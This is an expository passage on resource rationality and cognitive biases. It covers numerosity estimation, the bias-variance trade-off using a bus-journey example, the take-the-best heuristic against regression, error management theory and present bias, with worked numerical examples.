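Researchers can test exactly where a limit lies in another kind of quick judgement, estimating the number of dots in a cloud. People who only glance at the dots tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2025) compared two explanations for this in *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time*. One, like policy compression, assumes that moving away from a default answer uses up a limited supply of bits. The other assumes that a short look gives an imprecise impression, which people combine sensibly with what they expect to see.

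As a simplified example of the second explanation, suppose displays usually have about 20 dots and someone looks at one with 80. If the look is so short that the impression and the expectation should get equal weight, the best estimate is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or √(20 × 80) = 40. If the person looks four times as long, the weight on the impression rises from one-half to four-fifths, and the estimate rises to about 61. The bias comes from having too little time to look, and it shrinks as that time increases.

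Both explanations predict similar biases, but their predictions differ enough to tell them apart. Data from 400 people in four experiments fit the explanation based on a limit on seeing better. Lai and Gershman's results don't depend on this, since their pictures were easy to recognise. But the finding does mean that an explanation that works for one bias can be wrong for a similar one.

### When ignoring information predicts better

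Suppose someone wants to predict how long a bus journey takes. The true average is 20 minutes, but single journeys vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. The timetable says 18. One passenger always uses the timetable, and another uses the average of the journeys they have taken so far. Any prediction has an expected squared error of

*bias² + variance + noise.*

In statistics, bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if the person had seen different examples. Noise is the variation that nobody can predict, and it's the same for both passengers. The avoidable error is the squared bias plus the variance. The timetable has a bias of 2 minutes and no variance, so its avoidable error is 4. The average of *n* journeys has no bias and a variance of 36/*n*, so its avoidable error is 9 after four journeys, and it needs more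 than nine journeys to beat the timetable. Until then, the passenger who ignores experience predicts better, regardless of the time and effort involved.

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that many heuristics work this way. Their main example is a rule called take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in the 1990s. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person considers the most reliable clue first, such as whether the city has a top football team. If only one city has a team, the person chooses it and ignores everything else, even if the other city has a university, a trade fair and a fast rail link. If both or neither have a team, the person moves on to the next clue.

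In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on 20 real-world problems, which included predicting house prices and school drop-out rates. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight:

| Method | Clues used on average | Right on the data it learned from | Right on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
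| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old data better, partly by fitting chance patterns, and then did worse on new data. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that simple rules of this sort make substantial progress after only a few examples. This is because there is so little to learn. Suppose a clue points to the right answer in 80% of comparisons, and a person has to learn only which way it points. After one example, the person has the direction right 80% of the time and so chooses correctly 68% of the time. After three examples this rises to 74%, while knowing the direction for certain would give 80%.

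In a 2018 rebuttal, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best is equivalent to a Bayesian method that starts with infinitely strong assumptions about which clues matter. Bayesian methods combine prior assumptions with evidence, so weakening the assumptions produces a range of methods between take-the-best and regression. In all their simulations, methods in the middle of this range beat both.

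The bus example shows why giving some information less weight is better than ignoring it. After nine journeys, the timetable and the passenger's own average each have an avoidable error of 4. If the passenger takes the midpoint of the two, the bias falls to 1 minute and the variance to 1, so the avoidable error is 2.

This seems to be a convincing answer to the claim that ignoring information is best in itself. But the heuristic keeps its advantage over ordinary regression, and finding the right blend takes more calculation than using the timetable. Take-the-best therefore still seems to be a good trade-off, saving people a lot of work for a small loss of accuracy, but only where the rule's assumptions roughly hold. If the timetable were 5 minutes off, the average of just two journeys would be more accurate.

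### When one mistake is worse than the other

Some biases might help even a mind with unlimited time. Suppose someone hears a rustle in the grass that could be a snake. Jumping back from nothing uses 1 unit of energy, while ignoring a real snake does 1,000 units of harm. If *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss, it is best to jump whenever the chance of a snake is greater than

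*F / (F + M)*

which here is about 0.1%. Someone who follows this rule will nearly always jump for no reason, and will be right to do so. Martie Haselton and David Buss developed the idea into error management theory in 2000. They argued that when one mistake is much more harmful than its opposite, natural selection favours judgements that lean towards the less harmful one. This might explain why people tend to judge an approaching sound to be closer than it is.

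Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in 2010 that the argument supports biased actions better than biased beliefs. Someone who correctly puts the chance of a snake at 1% should jump anyway, without believing that one is probably there. Perhaps an exaggerated sense of danger saves time by sparing people from weighing chances and losses while the snake is close, but someone would have to show that the weighing takes too long.

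People's surroundings may also explain present bias, which is an extra preference for immediate rewards. Someone with this bias might take $60 today over $100 next month, but prefer $100 in seven months to $60 in six. One explanation is that worrying about money uses up mental capacity, so poorer people have less left for thinking ahead. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* tested this by prompting 479 people in rural China to think about scarcity, with a harder prompt for some than for others. The harder prompt had no significant effect on present bias. In one province, 48% of those given the harder prompt showed the bias in choices about money, compared with 55% of those given the easier one. This small difference is the opposite of what we would expect if the explanation were right, but the prompt may have been too mild to test it thoroughly.

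In *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity*, researchers instead varied how reliable the future was. Players in three experiments managed a limited budget in a game with stable and unstable periods, and those who suffered unpredictable losses shifted towards immediate rewards. This can be sensible. If each month brings a 10% chance of a loss that ruins a person's plans, a plan that pays off in six months succeeds only 53% of the time. Present bias can arise in such conditions without a shortage of thinking time, though a habit learned there could lead to poor choices in safer conditions.

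### Can the right cost excuse any bias?

Nearly any behaviour looks optimal if the theorist is free to choose how much time or effort it takes. Suppose acting takes 10 units of time and only right choices earn points. Deciding after one sample is the driver's best policy if each sample takes between 0.3 and 1.6 units, and deciding after seven is best if each takes between 0.09 and 0.12. Unless someone measures how long a sample takes in some other way, we can't tell from the number of samples whether the driver is rational.

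Lieder and Griffiths' method is open to this criticism. If a model's predictions fail, they advise researchers to revise their assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and try again. They defend this by calling resource rationality a "methodological device" for building precise models, not a finished theory of the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. That is a fair defence, but it also means that a successful model doesn't by itself show that evolution or learning produced the best trade-off.

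Particular models can fail, however. Enke and colleagues' students did not behave as the anchoring model predicted, and Heng and colleagues' data counted against one of the two limits they compared. Some results even suggest that people think too much. Lieder and Griffiths cite work in which people judging noisy displays gathered more evidence than the amount that would have earned them the most points. In planning studies, people's trade-off between decision quality and time was about 86% as good as the best possible, but they agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

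The best evidence for resource rationality comes from a strategy that researchers derived before they looked for it in people. Lieder and colleagues used a computer method to find the best heuristic for choosing among several bets when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. The method produced a rule that nobody had described before, which was to check only what each bet pays in the most likely case and take the first one that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used the rule in the kinds of problem for which it was best. A similar test of the speed of thought would first measure how long a mental sample takes and predict from that how many samples people will use when the stakes change.
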